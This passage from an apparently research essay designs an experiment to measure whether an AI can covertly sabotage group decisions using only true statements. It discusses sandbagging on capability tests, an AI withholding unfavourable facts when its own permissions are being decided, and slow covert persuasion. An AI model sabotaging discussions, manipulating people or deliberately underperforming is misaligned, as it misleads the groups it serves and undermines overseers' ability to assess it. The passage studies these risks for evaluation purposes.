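Two people who don't know the condition would then read everything the fourth participants wrote. This is manageable, because Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator sent about seven messages per group, and at that rate 140 groups would produce roughly 1,000 messages. The readers would also mark true statements that could have misled someone, and the members would take a short quiz to identify any ratings they remembered wrongly. If a group failed even though its members believed nothing false, the AI probably caused the failure by interfering with the discussion.

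The researchers should keep groups in the analysis even if a false statement got through, because removing them would undo the random assignment. They should also report how many groups this affected. If there were many, the experiment did not test sabotage without lying.

### How many groups it would take

Suppose 56.5% of groups choose correctly with the talkative AI and 40% with the saboteur AI. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number of groups they need in each condition is

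n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.565 × 0.435 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.565 − 0.40)² ≈ 140

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many groups.

With three members per group, 140 groups require 420 people per condition. Seven conditions require 2,940 people, plus 280 human saboteurs. Paying each of them the $3.75 that Alsobay and colleagues paid would cost about $12,000 before bonuses and fees, which is cheap for a safety test of a major model. Using the stricter 0.5% significance level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims would raise the number of groups per condition from 140 to about 238.

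Measuring uplift, or how much more damage human saboteurs do with an AI's help, would require a larger experiment. If saboteurs cut the success rate to 48% alone and to 40% with an AI, the researchers would need about 600 groups in each of those two conditions to detect the difference.

The task also has to be easier than those in earlier experiments. The 56.5% success rate is for Córdova and colleagues' groups with an AI facilitator. Only 32.6% of groups succeeded without one, which leaves a saboteur few good decisions to spoil. If it spoiled about three in ten of those successes, as in the example above, the rate would fall from 32.6% to 23.1%, and detecting the drop would take about 344 groups per condition.

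In Alsobay and colleagues' study, unaided groups chose the best of three cities 31% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing at random. A saboteur that merely confused such groups could not be detected from their success rate.

The researchers could show everyone more of the ratings and run pilots until slightly more than half of the unaided groups succeed. The helpful AI would then have room to raise the success rate, and the saboteur would have room to lower it. They would also need several equally difficult versions of the task. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) shows that this is possible for hidden-profile tasks.

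### Why a good detector would mostly accuse honest people

Suppose someone uses the transcripts to train a program that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of honest participants. If a forum runs it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are saboteurs, it flags 90 of the 100 saboteurs and 495 of the 9,900 honest people, so only about 15% of the people it flags are saboteurs.

This problem would not show up in the experiment, because half of its fourth participants are saboteurs and about 95% of the same program's accusations among them would be correct. Since the share of correct accusations depends on how common saboteurs are, the researchers should report how often a detector misses saboteurs and how often it flags honest people.

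A second, independent check with the same error rates would do much better, leaving 81 saboteurs and about 25 honest people under suspicion. But real checks are rarely independent. If one program flags someone for objecting to everything, another probably will too. The honest-dissenter condition would show how often this happens.

A platform that monitors real debate therefore shouldn't remove or silence people because of a single flag, but it could ask everyone what facts they haven't yet shared. A committee with independent grounds for suspicion can rely on the detector more. If one participant in five were a saboteur, about 82% of the detector's flags would be correct.

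### Starting with cheaper groups

Researchers could first run the whole experiment with AI agents in place of the three human members. This would show whether the saboteur can follow its instructions, whether the truth filter works and whether the outcome measures detect any effect. The AI groups would need their own comparison conditions, because Wan and colleagues found that honest agents lose many critical facts in ordinary discussion.

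If the saboteur can't keep track of who has said what, there is little reason to pay human participants yet. If it can, the AI stage still can't clear the model, because people may respond to it differently from AI agents. Simulated people can also change how the model under test behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than in real ones.

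The first stage with human participants could compare only the saboteur AI with the talkative AI, which would take 840 people. If the saboteur did noticeable harm, the researchers could add the remaining conditions, provided they had set the rule for continuing in advance.

### Ability and inclination

Ordering an AI to sabotage a group can show whether it is able to, but not whether it would do so without the order. To test that, researchers could have the AI facilitate a meeting, with no instruction to sabotage it, where the group decides something that affects the AI, such as whether to extend its permissions. They would then repeat the meeting with the same facts but a decision about another system. If the AI left out unfavourable facts only when its own permissions were at stake, that would be a worrying sign.

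These tests can use AI-only groups, which makes it easier to run many meetings. That matters because unprompted sabotage may be rare. If none appeared in 1,000 meetings, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 meetings in every million.

A low score on the ability test may underestimate the harm a model can do, because the model may be deliberately underperforming (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The helpful condition provides a partial check, since good facilitation and good sabotage both require keeping track of who knows what. A model that facilitates very well but sabotages very badly may be underperforming on purpose. It may also just be refusing a harmful request, so developers should test a version that will attempt the sabotage.

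### Campaigns that last for months

A twenty-minute chat is too short to test how an AI could influence a group over months of meetings. The best evidence on slow, hidden influence comes from Velez and colleagues, who gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

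The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but the subject still never came up for 40% of users.

This is reassuring about secret persuasion by a personal assistant, but less so about committees. Committee members have to discuss the matter in front of them, so a saboteur has a chance to influence the discussion at every meeting. The saboteur also doesn't need to change anyone's attitude.

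A longer version of the proposed experiment could have each group make one decision a week for eight weeks, with the same fourth participant throughout, who could then bring up old quarrels. Meetings of the same group resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of meetings of separate groups. If the correlation between a group's results were 0.3, which is only a guess, eight meetings would provide as much information as about 2.6 independent ones, and each condition would need about 55 groups. Keeping 55 groups of volunteers together for two months would probably be harder than recruiting 140 groups for an afternoon, especially if effective sabotage made volunteers want to quit.

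### Consent

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like this to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Such trials need informed consent, independent review, evidence that no safer method would work, the smallest effective dose and protection for third parties. The AI-only stage helps show what researchers can't learn without people. Invented candidates keep the dose low and protect outsiders, whereas a saboteur in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment could have redirected real money.

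Before agreeing to take part, everyone would learn that some groups include an AI or a person with hidden instructions to hinder the discussion. This warning would make members warier than a real committee, and they may distrust each other. Comparisons would remain fair because every condition would have the same warning, but the measured harm might be smaller than among unsuspecting people. Yan and colleagues didn't mention AI until afterwards and received no complaints. Their approach is more realistic, but surprising people is harder to justify when the experiment is meant to damage their group's work.

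Any participant could leave without losing pay, and if one did, the others could too. At the end, the researchers would reveal the fourth participant's role and the right answer, much as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) did. In a group, this would also clear any honest member whom the others had started to suspect.

An ethics committee should read a test's prompts as well as its consent form, and it should be able to stop the experiment. The University of Zurich's ethics committee called a secret AI experiment on Reddit users "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent,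 according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*.

### Whether publishing would help attackers

The general tactics have been public for years in the OSS manual. Publishing test results would also reveal which model does the most damage, which instructions work best and what the most effective transcripts look like. The instructions and transcripts would help an attacker far more than they would help a committee defend itself.

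The researchers could publish the design, the success rates, any detector's error rates and the defences that worked, but show the saboteur's prompts and full transcripts only to vetted teams. This conflicts with *Principles and Guidelines*, which says researchers should share all their materials, including AI prompts. Having vetted teams independently verify the results in private is a reasonable compromise, because a frightening result is of little use if nobody can check it. Restricting the transcripts would also help keep them out of later models' training data, from which those models might learn to recognise the test.

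Withholding everything wouldn't be much safer. Reddit's moderators feared that publishing the Zurich study would encourage imitators, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish it. But a summary of the results still circulated, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed the AI accounts' tactics.

### Which results should change people's minds

Concern should rise if groups with the saboteur AI do clearly worse than both groups with the talkative AI and groups with the honest dissenter, nearly all the saboteur's statements are true, and neither members nor reviewers can identify it. Concern should rise further if an AI's help makes ordinary people much better saboteurs, because far more people could then sabotage a group. If the talkative AI does as much damage as the saboteur, limiting how much an AI can write may be enough to fix the problem.

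Finding no harm is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough. With 140 groups per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points either way, so the experiment could find no difference even if the saboteur had a serious effect. To rule out a fall of more than ten points, the researchers would need about 300 groups per condition, assuming the saboteur really has no effect and they accept a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out such a fall.

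Concern should also fall if the saboteur succeeds at first but fails once members have to list their private facts before discussing anyone. The model would be just as capable, but a committee could protect itself with a rule that takes about five minutes to follow.
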